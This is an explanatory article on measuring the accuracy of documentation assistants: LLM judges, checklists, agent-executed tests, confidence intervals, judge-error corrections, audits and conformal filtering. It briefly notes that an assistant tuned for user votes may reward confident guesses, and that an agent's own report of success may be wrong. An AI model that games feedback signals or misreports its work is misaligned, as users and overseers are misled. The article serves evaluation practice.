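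The difference in tasks probably explains much of the gap between the two studies. At Ciena, the people and the judge both compared answers with reference answers, and the judge's instructions reflected how the company's experts reason. The Nokia writer used knowledge of the product to look for errors, while the judge followed a general-purpose scale. The two studies also used different statistics, so 0.88 and 0.27 are not directly comparable. A company can hope for agreement like Ciena's only if it writes the judge's instructions for its own subject and tests the judge on its own answers.

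Even good grading instructions suit some users better than others. One of Ciena's reference answers lists the pins that a product can connect to, but its judge also accepts an answer that explains how to work out the pins, because an engineer can do that. Someone who has never used backup software needs the actual steps. The rule to ignore differences in length could also cause trouble for Tern, because a judge might treat the missing warning as only a difference in length.

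### Errors that judges make

Judges often accept answers that add something to the reference. The instructions for the Wix questions in *RIT-RAG* allow this if the additions are "not factually wrong". But the judge sees only the question, the answer and the reference answer, so it usually has no way to check the additions. Suppose the assistant gives the steps and the warning, then falsely adds that Tern moves the replaced file to the recycle bin. Nothing in the reference answer directly contradicts this, so the judge may well pass it. A separate check against the guide would be more likely to catch the error. For extra information, Cohen and colleagues told their judge to check only whether it stops users from solving their problem.

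A yes-or-no grade can also hide how much an answer leaves out. Pulivarthi and colleagues compared a simple pipeline with an agent called Interact-RAG on the Wix questions, using Claude Haiku 4.5 to write the answers. The pipeline was right more often, on 79.5% of questions against 71.5% for the agent. But the same judge rated the agent's answers as more comprehensive, at 0.77 against 0.66 for the pipeline.

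The agent's higher mark for comprehensiveness may partly reflect the length of its answers, since judges tend to give long, polished answers higher marks. A company can test for this by having someone lengthen 50 good answers without adding facts, then checking whether their scores rise. It can also delete the warning from 50 good answers and count how many still pass. For Tern, the deletion test would be more informative than an overall agreement figure because it measures the error that matters most.

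There is less evidence that judges favour models from their own company. In the Wix results, the GPT-4o judge ranked GPT-4o first, but it also ranked Claude 3.7 above GPT-4o mini. At Nokia, the GPT-4 judge ranked GPT-3.5 below Mistral 7B, while the human writer preferred GPT-3.5. Tamber and colleagues also found little sign of favouritism in their small test. These comparisons are too small to rule it out, but it is easy to avoid the risk by using a judge from a different company. Pulivarthi and colleagues, for example, used a Google model to grade answers from Anthropic's and OpenAI's models.

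### When experts disagree

Experts make mistakes and have different standards, which limits how well any judge can score when compared with them. Suppose two experts each give the wrong grade to 5.3% of answers, and their mistakes are independent. They will agree on about 90% of the answers (0.947² + 0.053²). A perfect judge would agree with either expert on only 94.7% of answers, and a company that saw this figure might try to improve the judge even though it had no faults.

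A majority vote of three experts lowers the error rate to about 0.8%, so a perfect judge would agree with the majority about 99.2% of the time. The vote helps much less if the experts share their mistakes. For example, if all three trust the guide, they will all mark "90 days" as correct.

A company therefore needs to know how often its experts agree before it can interpret a judge's score. De Souza and colleagues had only one writer, and Khamsepour and colleagues don't report how often Ciena's experts agreed. The correlation of 0.88 might already be close to the highest possible, or a better judge might improve on it.

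### Checklists of required facts

Experts can settle many of these disagreements in advance by listing what an answer must contain. A checklist for the question about restoring the report might look like this:

| Required fact | Critical | In the assistant's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Open Backups | Yes | Yes |
| Select yesterday's backup and the file | Yes | Yes |
| Click Restore | Yes | Yes |
| Restoring replaces the current file | Yes | No |
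| Copy the current file before restoring | No | No |

The assistant's answer contains three of the five facts, or 60%, but it fails because one of the missing facts is critical. If it had also included the warning, it would have scored 80% and passed, even without the advice to make a copy. DoGBench treats critical defects similarly.

A judge usually still checks the answer, but with a narrower question for each fact. "Does the answer state that restoring replaces the current file?" leaves much less room for opinion than "Is this answer correct?" The wording of each item also matters. If the last item were only "Copy the current file", an answer that said to copy the file after restoring it would get credit, even though that advice is useless.

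Checklists do not catch false additions, such as the claim about the recycle bin, so the experts should also list the most dangerous things an answer could say. Checklists also take time to write. Pulivarthi and colleagues had a model write 317 questions about IBM's documentation, each with a reference answer and a list of facts for checking completeness. Tern's makers could have a model draft lists in the same way, starting with questions about restoring and deleting files, but an expert should decide which facts are critical. They would have to recheck the lists and the reference answers after each release.

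### Carrying out the steps

A person or a program can also test an answer by following its instructions. WixQA's annotators checked the reference answers in the simulated set this way. This method can reveal errors in the help articles that reviewers can't find by only comparing the answer with the articles.

Cohen and colleagues needed to check their reference answers only once. A company that wanted to test its assistant's answers this way would have to repeat the work after every change to the assistant, so it would probably want to automate it. For the question about the report, Tern's makers could proceed as follows:

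1. A script installs Tern 5.2 on a test machine, creates a report, backs it up with yesterday's date, and then edits it.
2. An agent receives the assistant's answer and carries out the steps.
3. Another script checks whether yesterday's version is back and whether the edited version still exists anywhere.
4. The machine returns to its original state for the next question.

The assistant's answer fails because the edited version is gone. If the first script had not edited the report after the backup, the two versions would have been identical and the answer would have passed. So somebody has to think of a situation in which the advice is dangerous, and the test has to reproduce it.

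*Connecting AI Agents to Live Discrete Element Simulations* (Han, Uzuoka and Ueda, 2026) describes a project that comes close to this method. The project connects agents to two programs that simulate sand and soil as thousands of particles. An agent can search a program's documentation, run commands in the program and inspect the results. The team reports that it verified its copy of the documentation in a running program, but doesn't explain how. The team's account of what the agents did is more useful.

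In one session, an agent had to match a simulation to a laboratory test on sand. It first ran 18 small trials. Five returned errors, and in four of those the agent had not checked the documentation first. One error occurred because the agent had left out a command, which the program named in its message. But Tern might replace a file without any message, so the script has to check the files themselves.

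The agent fixed each of the five errors on its next attempt. This ability is useful when the agent is doing a job, but it can hide errors when the agent is testing an answer. A capable agent might work around a wrong step, or copy the current file before a risky restore without being told to. The answer would then pass, even though a beginner who followed it would get stuck or lose work. The instructions should therefore limit the agent to what the answer says and make it stop at the first step that doesn't work. The company should also record every action to check that the agent followed these instructions.

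The steps can also fail without producing an error message. The agent's first full simulation ran to the end, but the simulated sand was five times as strong as the real sand. The agent traced this to a speed limit on the walls pressing on the sand. A company should not rely on the agent's own report of success either. In a separate test, Han and colleagues had a small model operate one of the programs and compared its answer with the program's actual state.

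Running the model is affordable. When seven models attempted the sand task three times each, a session cost between $0.10 and $6.23, and restoring a file is a much shorter task. Building and maintaining the test installations would probably cost more than running the model.

The method also has limits that spending more would not remove. A test on one machine does not show what happens on another operating system or with different permissions. The agent can quickly see that Tern rejects 90 days, but to confirm that Tern keeps backups for 60 days, it would have to wait or move the machine's clock forward. Many answers, such as an explanation of what a backup is, contain no steps to test. Steps can also work but solve a problem the user didn't have.

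A company can test its guide in a similar way. *Evaluating Repository-level Software Documentation via Question Answering and Feature-Driven Development* criticises judges that rate documentation on vague scales with labels such as "slightly helpful". It instead has a model use the documentation for tasks with known answers, such as finding which files implement a feature or filling in missing technical details. Tern's makers could test each new page this way before the assistant starts using it.

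### Finding the fault

To find out whether a wrong answer means repairing the search, the writing or the guide, the company can start by grading the retrieved passages separately from the answer. Cohen and colleagues did this for questions a model had written from Wix's articles. The passages contained nearly all the information needed, but the answers scored only 83 to 87% for factuality, so most of the lost points must have come from the writing or the grading. On the questions from customers, switching from BM25 to embeddings raised the passages' score by eight points but improved GPT-4o's answers by only two.

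Khamsepour and colleagues' results show how the separate scores can locate a fault. When the team added only the step that extracts relevant text from each page, the basic chatbot's answers became less correct. The passages also supported less of the reference answer (61.5%, down from 73.3%), so the step was probably discarding information the model needed. Yet this version's answers matched their passages better than those of any other partial version, scoring 97.9%, so a company that checked answers only against the passages would have picked the worst version.

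The separate scores can also mislead, because a system with a lower passage score can give more correct answers. When the same team instead added two sizes of passage, the passage score fell to 63.9%, but the answers became more correct. On the Wix questions, Pulivarthi and colleagues compared two agents that used Claude Haiku 4.5. PageIndex, which navigates by tables of contents, read 52.5% of the passages listed as evidence in the test, while an agent with ordinary search read 70.8%. But PageIndex answered 93.0% of the questions correctly, and the other agent answered 84.5%. The lists may have left out other pages with the same information. PageIndex also read far less irrelevant text, which may have made the answers easier to write.

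Irrelevant passages can make answers worse. Mereu and colleagues included a question about whether there is an easy way to create a dialog box. GPT-4o mini's answer scored 3 out of 5 with no documents. The search found nothing useful and returned forum posts about audio software. When the model was given three or four of these posts, the score fell to 1.

A search can also find the right document but return a passage that leaves out the information needed. In one example from *RIT-RAG*, an agent had to divide a company's current assets by its current liabilities. It found the correct balance sheet, but the passage cut off the table just before the total for liabilities. After ten searches, the agent added the rows it could see to a figure from a different filing, and answered 2.37 instead of 1.73. A grader who recorded only that the search had found the right document would have blamed the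 error on how the agent wrote its answer.

A more direct test is to give the model the right passages and ask again. In the invented test of Tern's assistant, 27 of the 272 answerable questions got wrong answers. Suppose the team reruns these 27 in three ways:

| What the model receives | Right answers out of 27 |
|---|---|
| The same passages as before | 3 |
| The same passages plus the right ones | 14 |
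| Only the right passages | 18 |

Repeating the question with the same passages gives three right answers because the model's output varies between attempts. Without this comparison, the team would credit those three to the new passages. Adding the right passages fixes about 11 more, so the search had probably missed something the model needed. Removing the other passages fixes another four, which suggests that irrelevant or outdated pages had misled the model. If the assistant is an agent, the team must also turn off its search tool for these reruns, or the agent may find the misleading pages again.

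Nine answers are still wrong when the model is given only the right passages, and somebody should read them. If an answer matches the test item's "answer according to the guide" but not its reference answer, as "90 days" does, the guide needs correcting. If the passage is clear and the model misread it, the team can change the prompt or the model. If the answer looks right to an expert, the reference answer or the judge may be wrong.

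## What a measured accuracy figure supports

Suppose Tern's makers test their assistant, find that 190 of its 200 answers are right, and advertise it as "95% accurate". A buyer can't tell from this figure alone how often users will get a true answer. The buyer would also need to know what the testers counted as right, which questions they asked, which versions of the guide and the model they used, and how much of the result could be due to chance.

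### What the 95% counts

Suppose the team actually asked 250 questions. The assistant declined to answer 50 of them, and for 30 of those the guide really had no answer. Of the 200 answers it gave, 190 matched the guide, but six of the 190 repeated errors in the guide, such as the 90-day maximum. The same test then supports four figures:

| What the team counts | Result |
|---|---|
| Answers that match the guide | 190 of 200 (95%) |
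| Answers that are true of Tern 5.2 | 184 of 200 (92%) |
| Questions with a true answer or a justified refusal | 214 of 250 (86%) |
| Questions with a true answer | 184 of 250 (74%) |

A user deciding whether to rely on an answer they have received needs the 92% figure. A prospective buyer also needs the last two figures, which show how often the assistant will be useful. The advertised 95% is the least useful of the four to both, because it measures agreement with a document that is partly wrong.

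### How far luck could have moved the result

Even if all 190 answers were true, another 200 questions would have given a slightly different score. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated samples. (It is a coincidence that the assistant also scored 95%.) If *p* is the share of right answers among *n* questions, and z = 1.96, the Wilson interval is

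[ p + z²/2n ± z × √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

For 190 out of 200 it runs from 91.0% to 97.3%. The assistant could be wrong about 3% of the time or 9% of the time, and the test can't tell which. More questions narrow the range, but slowly:

| Questions | Interval for a score of 95% |
|---|---|
| 100 | 88.8% to 97.8% |
| 200 | 91.0% to 97.3% |
| 400 | 92.4% to 96.7% |
| 1,000 | 93.5% to 96.2% |
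| 2,000 | 94.0% to 95.9% |

Many evaluations use a simpler formula, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), which gives 92.0% to 98.0% for a score of 95% on 200 questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested it on simulated results where they knew the true accuracy. With 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one for small tests.

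The simple formula fails when a test finds no errors, because the confidence interval shrinks to a single point at 100%. Suppose experts check 300 answers about restoring files and find nothing wrong. An assistant with a 1% error rate would still get all 300 right about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.049), so the test rules out error rates above about 1% with 95% confidence, but not lower ones. In general, when experts find no errors in *n* answers, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. If 4,000 users a month ask about restoring files, a 1% error rate means about 40 of them get a wrong answer and may lose work.

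These formulas also assume that the questions are independent. If the team wrote 50 questions and reworded each one four ways, the assistant will tend to get all four versions right or all four wrong. Bowyer and colleagues give the usual adjustment to the standard error (SE), which is the square root of p(1 − p)/n in the simple formula:

clustered SE = √( SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (yᵢ − p)(yⱼ − p) )

Here yᵢ is 1 if answer *i* is right and 0 if it is wrong, and the sum covers every ordered pair of different questions from the same group. When answers in a group tend to be right or wrong together, the sum is positive and the error grows. If every group's answers are either all right or all wrong, 200 questions in groups of four provide only as much information as 50 independent questions, and the interval widens to about 85% to 98%. In the team's simulations, even the adjusted intervals were too narrow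 when there were few groups.

Three attempts at each of 200 questions also provide less evidence than one attempt at each of 600 questions. Accounting for repeated attempts can more than triple the standard error, according to earlier work cited in *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for these calculations.

A confidence interval does not correct for test questions that differ from the ones users ask. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy over the wider population of similar questions. The Wilson interval estimates accuracy over the wider population, and it is valid only if the test questions are a random sample from that population. If a model wrote the 200 questions from the guide, the interval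 describes accuracy on questions of that kind and may not contain the accuracy that users experience.

### From claims to answers

Companies often measure accuracy per claim, which gives a higher number than measuring it per answer. For example, arc42, a project that publishes templates for documenting software, offers a sample requirement for a customer-support assistant. The company must check at least 500 representative question-answer pairs each week, and retrieved passages must support at least 98% of the factual claims in the answers.

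Suppose each answer contains eight claims. The weekly sample then has 4,000 claims, and the 98% target allows 80 of them to be unsupported. If unsupported claims occur independently, the chance that all eight claims in an answer are supported is 0.98⁸, or about 85%. The assistant can therefore meet its target while about one answer in seven contains an unsupported claim.

Errors usually cluster, because a single wrong passage can spoil several claims in the same answer. An assistant that retrieves the version 4 guide may get the retention period, the menu and the file limit wrong all at once. The number of affected answers depends heavily on how the 80 claims fall:

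| Distribution of the 80 unsupported claims | Answers affected | Fully grounded answers |
|---|---|---|
| One per affected answer | 80 | 84% |
| Independent | About 75 | 85% |
| Four per affected answer | 20 | 96% |
| Eight per affected answer | 10 | 98% |

Independence is close to the worst case, so 85% is a cautious estimate. A company that has already checked the claims can count the affected answers and report that number too.

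When errors cluster in the same answers, fewer answers contain an error, but the weekly accuracy figure is less certain. With 4,000 independent claims, the interval around 98% is 97.5% to 98.4%. If the eight claims in each answer are always all right or all wrong, the sample is effectively 500 answers, and the interval widens to 96.4% to 98.9%. In that case, an assistant with a true rate of 97.5% would meet the target in more than a quarter of weeks. An assistant with a true rate of exactly 98% would miss the target about half the time under either assumption, so one bad week is weak evidence that the last software change caused a problem.

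The arc42 sample also requires that no sampled answer contain an unsupported claim about subjects such as prices, data retention or security. If 50 of the 500 answers concern these subjects, a week with no unsupported claims is still consistent with an error rate of up to about 6% among those answers. Thirteen weeks like this, with 650 answers on these subjects, would lower that limit to below 0.5%, provided nothing changed over that period. The requirement covers only support from the retrieved passages, so "You can keep backups for 90 days" would pass every week if a passage supported it, even if it were false.

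### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

Few companies can pay people to check 4,000 claims a week, so most will use a judge, and judges make mistakes in both directions. The judge's sensitivity is the share of right answers that it passes, and its specificity is the share of wrong answers that it fails. The pass rate mixes right answers that pass with wrong ones that slip through:

pass rate = accuracy × sensitivity + (1 − accuracy) × (1 − specificity)

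Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, solve this for the accuracy, using a correction that dates from 1978:

accuracy = (pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose Tern's experts collect 100 answers they know are right and 100 they know are wrong. The judge passes 98 of the right ones and 30 of the wrong ones, so its sensitivity is 0.98 and its specificity is 0.70. It then passes 90% of 2,000 new answers. The corrected accuracy is (0.90 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.98 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.60/0.68, or about 88%.

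With this judge, the raw pass rate overstates the accuracy of any assistant below about 94% and understates the accuracy of any assistant above that. A perfect assistant would score 98%, because the judge rejects 2% of correct answers. These error rates therefore make the difference between good and mediocre assistants look smaller than it is.

The correction also shows that the company's accuracy figure is less certain than it looks. Taken at face value, a score of 90% on 2,000 answers has a margin of error of about 1.3 points. The interval that Lee and colleagues recommend also allows for uncertainty in the judge's error rates, which were each estimated from only 100 answers, and it runs from about 84% to 94%. If the experts had ignored the judge and graded 200 randomly chosen answers, the interval would have been slightly narrower. Lee and colleagues also tried seven judges on Chatbot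 Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers. None was accurate enough to make the corrected figure more precise than human labels alone, though one of the cheaper judges was on an easier benchmark.

Fiedler (2026) warns in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* against reusing a judge's error rates after changing the model that writes the answers. Suppose Tern's makers switch to a model that is also right 88% of the time but whose wrong answers are more persuasive, so the judge's specificity falls from 0.70 to 0.50. The judge now passes 92% of answers. Correcting that figure with the old specificity gives an accuracy of about 92%, so accuracy appears to have risen by nearly four points when it hasn't changed.

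In Fiedler's test, two models answered biology questions, and the judge was much better at detecting one model's errors than the other's. When the correction used the same error rates for both models, it gave the wrong model the higher accuracy, with high confidence. Before trusting a corrected figure, Fiedler suggests checking that the judge's sensitivity plus specificity, minus 1, is well above zero, because the correction divides by this value and a small one magnifies every mistake. The value should also be about the same for both models in a comparison. Measuring it for each model requires new labels, which removes much of the saving.

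### Combining many judge scores with a few expert grades

Prediction-powered inference makes better use of the same labour. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed it for any situation with a few reliable labels and many cheap predictions, and it assumes nothing about how the predictions were made. For a documentation assistant, the estimate is

accuracy = judge's pass rate on all the other answers + (experts' pass rate − judge's pass rate on the sample that both graded)

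Suppose experts grade 200 random answers and pass 180 of them, or 90%. The judge passes 184 of the same 200, or 92%, so it is two points too generous. The judge also grades 2,000 other answers and passes 90%. Subtracting the two points gives an estimated accuracy of 88%. The judge's higher pass rate on the experts' sample suggests that the sample happened to contain easier questions than usual, which made the experts' 90% slightly too high.

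If the experts and the judge disagree about only eight of the 200 answers, the margin is about 3.1 points. Using the experts' grades alone, it would be 4.2 points, and the experts would have to grade about 370 answers to reduce it to 3.1. The sensitivity and specificity correction would give 4.6 points on the same data. This is consistent with *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which proves that for large samples prediction-powered inference always has a smaller variance than that correction.

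A bad judge can make the estimate worse than the experts' grades by themselves. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by giving the judge a weight, λ:

accuracy = experts' pass rate + λ × (judge's pass rate on the other answers − judge's pass rate on the sample)

With λ = 1 this is the original method, and with λ = 0 it ignores the judge. The software sets λ from the data, giving more weight to a judge that tracks the experts closely. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) uses the same estimator and notes that, for any fixed λ, the estimate is right on average even when the judge is biased.

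Prediction-powered inference depends on a random sample of labelled answers. If Tern's makers used their balanced set of 100 right and 100 wrong answers instead, the experts' pass rate would be 50% and the judge's 64%. The estimate would be 90% + (50% − 64%) = 76%, which is 12 points below the corrected figure. Lee and colleagues therefore prefer the older correction, which still works when the labelled answers are easier or harder than the live ones, as long as the judge's error rates stay the same. A company should use prediction-powered inference if it can draw a fresh random sample, and the older correction, with its wider interval, if it has only an old or hand-picked set.

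Both methods estimate what the experts would have decided, so neither removes an error that the experts share with the guide.

### Advertised accuracy and measured accuracy

Sellers of legal research tools made some of the boldest claims about retrieval, and researchers have tested those claims more thoroughly than most. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, told customers that it avoided hallucinations by relying on trusted content. For *Hallucination-Free?*, researchers at Stanford and Yale put 202 questions to three of these tools in spring 2024. They registered the questions in advance so that they couldn't choose them to suit the results. They read every answer themselves and counted it as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support what the answer said.

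| Product | Accurate | Incomplete or refused | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | About 20% | 62% | 17% |

LexisNexis's claim was narrower than it sounded because it covered only whether a linked document existed. When Lexis+ AI was asked about the notable opinions of a judge who never existed, it linked to a real case in which someone else wrote the opinion. The same claim would be true of a Tern assistant that linked every answer to a real page of the guide, even if every answer were wrong.

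Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI have the same hallucination rate in the table, but if incomplete responses are left out, roughly a fifth of Lexis+ AI's answers were hallucinated, compared with nearly half of Ask Practical Law AI's. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and Lexis+ AI's averaged 219, so each Westlaw answer had more chances to include a mistake.

With 202 questions, the interval around 17% is about 12% to 23%, enough to refute a claim of zero. The figure is much weaker evidence about today's products. LexisNexis had released a second version of its product before the study appeared, and LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* notes that the study does not cover the companies' later assistants, CoCounsel and Protégé. *Commit or Abstain?* (October 2026) still cites 17% to 33% as evidence about commercial legal research tools.

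Later tests are less complete. Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) put 200 questions from law firms to three specialist products and ChatGPT, and had lawyers and law librarians grade the answers without knowing which product wrote them. Accuracy ranged from 78% to 81%, too close to rank the products, and all four scored higher than practising lawyers working without AI. Graders could give partial credit, so 80% is an average mark, not the share of answers that were entirely right. Vals AI also let companies withdraw before publication. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major company did so after taking part, and neither LexisNexis nor Thomson Reuters is among the published results. Companies that expect or receive a poor score have the most reason to withdraw, so the published scores probably overstate how well such products perform.

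*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested tools that the two market leaders promote for comparing laws across all 50 US states, using 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance. Westlaw's tool was right 58% of the time and Lexis+ AI 64%, while answering "yes" to every question would have scored 50%. Westlaw's tool accepted only 300 characters, so its questions left out most of the background.

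The team's own system, STARA, scored 83%. The researchers found that many of its apparent errors were omissions in the reference answers, which government lawyers had compiled over six months. Correcting these raised STARA's score to 92%. The nine-point change is far larger than any sampling error on 1,647 questions, which shows how much a reported accuracy can depend on the answer key. But the researchers checked only answers that the key marked wrong, so the corrections could hardly lower the score. They also didn't make the same corrections for the commercial tools, so 92% isn't comparable with their 58% and 64%.

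Legal questions are harder to answer than questions about most user guides, so these error rates don't carry over to a documentation assistant. A buyer can still ask how the seller defines an error, who chose the test questions, and whether refusals count, since the same questions came up in these studies.

### Why the figure expires

An accuracy figure describes one combination of guide, program, model and users. If release 5.3 of Tern changes the default retention period to 45 days and nobody updates the guide, correct answers about that default become wrong even though the assistant hasn't changed. If the writers do update the guide, the new pages may compete with old ones in the search, as possibly happened at IBM. A provider may also replace a model without changing its name, as OpenAI did just before MDN launched AI Explain.

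A change in what users ask can lower accuracy even when everything else stays the same. In the earlier test, Tern's assistant was right on 95% of questions about setting up backups and 60% of questions about security. Its weighted accuracy was 87.3%. Suppose a data breach at another company makes the news, and security questions rise from 4% to 14% of the total while questions about setting up backups fall from 35% to 25%. Weighted accuracy would then drop to 83.8%.

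Tern's makers should therefore publish the figure with the date, the release, the version of the guide, the model and the source of the questions. They should also rerun the test set whenever the guide, the program, the model or the search settings change. Rerunning a fixed set won't reveal a change in what users ask, so they also have to look at live answers.

### Auditing live answers

Suppose Tern's assistant handles 20,000 questions a month, of which 4,000 are about restoring files. A monthly audit could work as follows:

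1. For every question, the software stores the conversation, the user's version of Tern and account type, the retrieved passages, the response, and the versions of the model, guide and search settings. The arc42 sample requires a similar record for every answer it samples.
2. A program draws 150 responses at random from those about restoring files and 150 from the rest, including refusals. Nobody may replace a response because it looks untypical.
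3. Experts grade each response by checking it in the user's version of Tern. They don't see the judge's grade or the user's vote. A second expert grades 60 of the responses independently to show how often the experts agree.
4. The team weights the two groups by their real shares and reports the result with its interval.

Suppose 132 of the 150 responses about restoring files are correct (88%), and 144 of the 150 other responses are correct (96%). The weighted accuracy is 0.2 × 88% + 0.8 × 96% = 94.4%, with a margin of error of about 2.7 points. For restoring files alone, the interval is 82% to 92%.

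Experts won't be able to grade every response. For example, a user may have asked "why won't it work" and left. If six of the 300 responses can't be graded, the team should report that number and calculate the accuracy twice, counting all six as right and then all six as wrong. Dropping them would remove some of the hardest questions from the sample.

An audit of this size can't detect small changes. The margin on the difference between two months is about 3.9 points, so a fall from 94% to 92% would look like chance. The margin would narrow, at little extra cost, if the judge graded all the other responses and the company combined its scores with the experts' within each group, using prediction-powered inference. The company should also run an audit straight after each release, in addition to the one at the end of the month.

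### Votes and support tickets

Most companies already collect the share of users who click a thumbs-up button and the number of support tickets, which are easier to obtain than an accuracy figure but don't measure correctness.

As on AI Explain, few users vote, and those who do vote before they know whether the answer was right. An administrator who is wrongly told that Tern can keep backups for 90 days may well click thumbs-up, because the answer is clear and welcome. The mistake comes to light in the third month, when a client asks for a file that Tern has already deleted, and by then nobody goes back to change the vote. An honest answer such as "The guide doesn't cover encryption" is more likely to get a thumbs-down, so a company that tunes its assistant to win votes could end up rewarding confident guesses.

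Support tickets fall when the assistant solves problems, but also when users give up, when the company makes its support address harder to find, or when a new release fixes a bug. A believable wrong answer prevents a ticket as well as a right one does, at least for a while, and a justified refusal often leads to a ticket. The company could test whether the assistant reduces tickets by showing it to a randomly chosen half of its users and comparing the two groups, but this would not establish whether any reduction came from true answers.

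Both numbers are still useful for finding individual mistakes. If a user gets an answer and contacts support about the same subject within a week, somebody should read that answer. The team should keep these cases out of the random sample's accuracy figure, because it chose them as likely mistakes. It should also add the questions to the set developers use to improve the assistant.

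## Statistical guarantees from filtering claims

An audit measures how often an assistant is wrong but doesn't change its answers. Conformal factuality lets a company choose an acceptable error rate, then uses software to delete doubtful claims from each answer to meet it. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) adapted the idea from conformal prediction, a general method for setting thresholds with a known error rate. The guarantee has a short proof and works with any language model. However, it depends on conditions that are easy to violate, and the software can meet it by deleting most of an answer.

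### Setting the threshold

The software first needs to score every claim, with higher scores for claims more likely to have support. An entailment model or a judge can provide the scores. Mohri and Hashimoto got their best results by having the model write five more answers to the same question and counting how many supported the claim.

The company also needs a calibration set, which is a set of questions whose answers people have labelled claim by claim before launch. With *n* calibration questions and an acceptable error rate α, the procedure is:

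1. For each calibration question, record the highest score of any unsupported claim in the answer. If every claim has support, record "none", which ranks below every number.
2. Sort the *n* recorded values from lowest to highest and take the one ranked k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. This value is the threshold.
3. In each live answer, keep only the claims that score above the threshold. A model then joins them into readable text without adding anything.

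A live answer then contains no unsupported claims with probability at least 1 − α. This guarantee covers whole answers, so it is stricter than a guarantee that 90% of claims have support.

Suppose Tern's experts label the answers to 19 questions. Eight answers have no unsupported claims. The values for the other 11 are 0.12, 0.20, 0.31, 0.38, 0.44, 0.52, 0.60, 0.67, 0.75, 0.83 and 0.94. For a 90% target, k = 20 × 0.9 = 18, and the 18th value is 0.83. An 80% target uses the 16th value, 0.67, and a 95% target uses the 19th, 0.94.

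A user then asks how to get yesterday's version of a report back, and the assistant's draft contains four claims:

| Claim | Score | 80% target | 90% target | 95% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Backups and select yesterday's backup | 0.96 | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| Choose the file and click Restore | 0.93 | Keep | Keep | Delete |
| Restoring replaces the current file | 0.79 | Keep | Delete | Delete |
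| Tern moves the replaced file to the recycle bin | 0.41 | Delete | Delete | Delete |

All three thresholds remove the false claim about the recycle bin. But the stricter 90% threshold also removes the warning, which makes the answer more dangerous even though everything left in it is true. A user who follows the remaining steps loses the morning's work.

This can happen because the method treats claims separately. According to *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025), Mohri and Hashimoto consider an output factual if the ground truth implies each claim in it. *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (Cherian, Gibbs and Candès, 2024) extends the guarantee to other faults, such as toxic content, but only if deleting a claim can never make them worse. This excludes missing warnings, because the filter can delete a warning and keep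 the step it applies to. A simple precaution is to join each risky step to its warning before scoring, so that the filter keeps or deletes them together.

### Why the guarantee holds

The proof assumes that the calibration questions and the live question are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. This is true if they are all random draws from the same stream of questions and the same assistant answers them.

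Let V be the highest score of any unsupported claim in the live answer. Nobody knows V, because nobody has labelled that answer. If no two values are equal, the argument is as follows:

1. Sort V together with the *n* calibration values. By exchangeability, V is equally likely to be in any of the n + 1 places.
2. V is below the threshold exactly when it is in one of the lowest *k* places, which has probability k/(n + 1).
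3. Since *k* is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up, this probability is at least 1 − α.
4. When V is below the threshold, so is every unsupported claim in the live answer, and the filter deletes them all.

Ties can only raise the probability. For Tern it is 18/20, or exactly 90% if there are no ties.

The same argument shows why a 95% target needs at least 19 calibration questions. With only 18, *k* would be 19 × 0.95 = 18.05, rounded up to 19, and there is no 19th value. The live answer has a 1 in 19 chance (5.3%) of containing the highest-scoring unsupported claim among the 19 answers, which is more than the 5% the target allows. No threshold based on the other 18 answers is guaranteed to remove that claim, so the software would have to delete everything. A 99% target needs at least 99 questions.

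The guarantee holds even if the scores are random, because the proof does not assume they are accurate. But random scores would make the filter delete far more true claims, so the quality of the scores determines how much of each answer remains.

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4's answers, written from memory, to 50 questions from each of three collections. They labelled the claims themselves. The measured rates closely followed the targets. For short biographies, the filter removed roughly half the claims and raised the share of answers without an unsupported claim from less than a third to about 80%. For questions people had typed into Google, it removed about a quarter of the claims and raised that share from 78% to 93%.

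### What the labels mean

The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the labels. Suppose Tern's experts wrongly accept the unsupported claims that scored 0.83 and 0.94, and the two answers containing them have no other unsupported claims. The values for both answers become "none", and the 18th value falls from 0.83 to 0.67. The company believes it has set a 90% target, but with correct labels this threshold would correspond to an 80% target.

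Such mistakes are likely, because people often disagree about whether a claim is supported. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-Based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), two graduate students labelled the same 200 claims from biographies and agreed on only 73%. GPT-5 nano, a small model, agreed with each student about 77% of the time, so the team used it to label the rest. That is a reasonable way to save labour, but the guarantee is then about whether GPT-5 nano would label a claim as supported.

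A supported claim can also be false. Mohri and Hashimoto allow the reference to be anything from an expert's answer to a set of web pages. If Tern's experts label claims by comparing them with the version 5 guide, they will label the outdated 90-day maximum as supported, and the filter will keep it if the claim's score is high enough.

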